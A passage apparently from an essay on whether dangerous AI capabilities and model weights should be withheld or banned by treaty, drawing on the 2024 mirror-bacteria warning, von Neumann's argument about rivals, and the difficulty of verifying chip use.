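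In December 2024, 38 scientists made a similar case in the journal *Science*. They warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards creating mirror life. They gave the warning when mirror life was probably at least ten years away, so nobody yet had a product to protect.

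Withholding a model that already exists is a weaker step, but it is reversible, since a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published. It therefore makes sense to withhold a model when nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

The usual objection to holding back a capability is that rivals will not stop. If the leading company held back alone and others were three months behind, it would delay the capability by about three months and lose its lead. Von Neumann made much the same argument about banned weapons in 1955. Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that a second team is often close behind.

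Supporters of a ban mostly agree, which is why they want a ban that binds everybody. They can point out that few organisations have enough specialised chips to train a leading model, so a treaty would have to restrain perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments, far fewer than the millions of people Bostrom's police would have to watch. But inspectors would have to verify how those chips were used, and the treaty would need stricter limits as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips. The treaty also would not affect models people have already downloaded.
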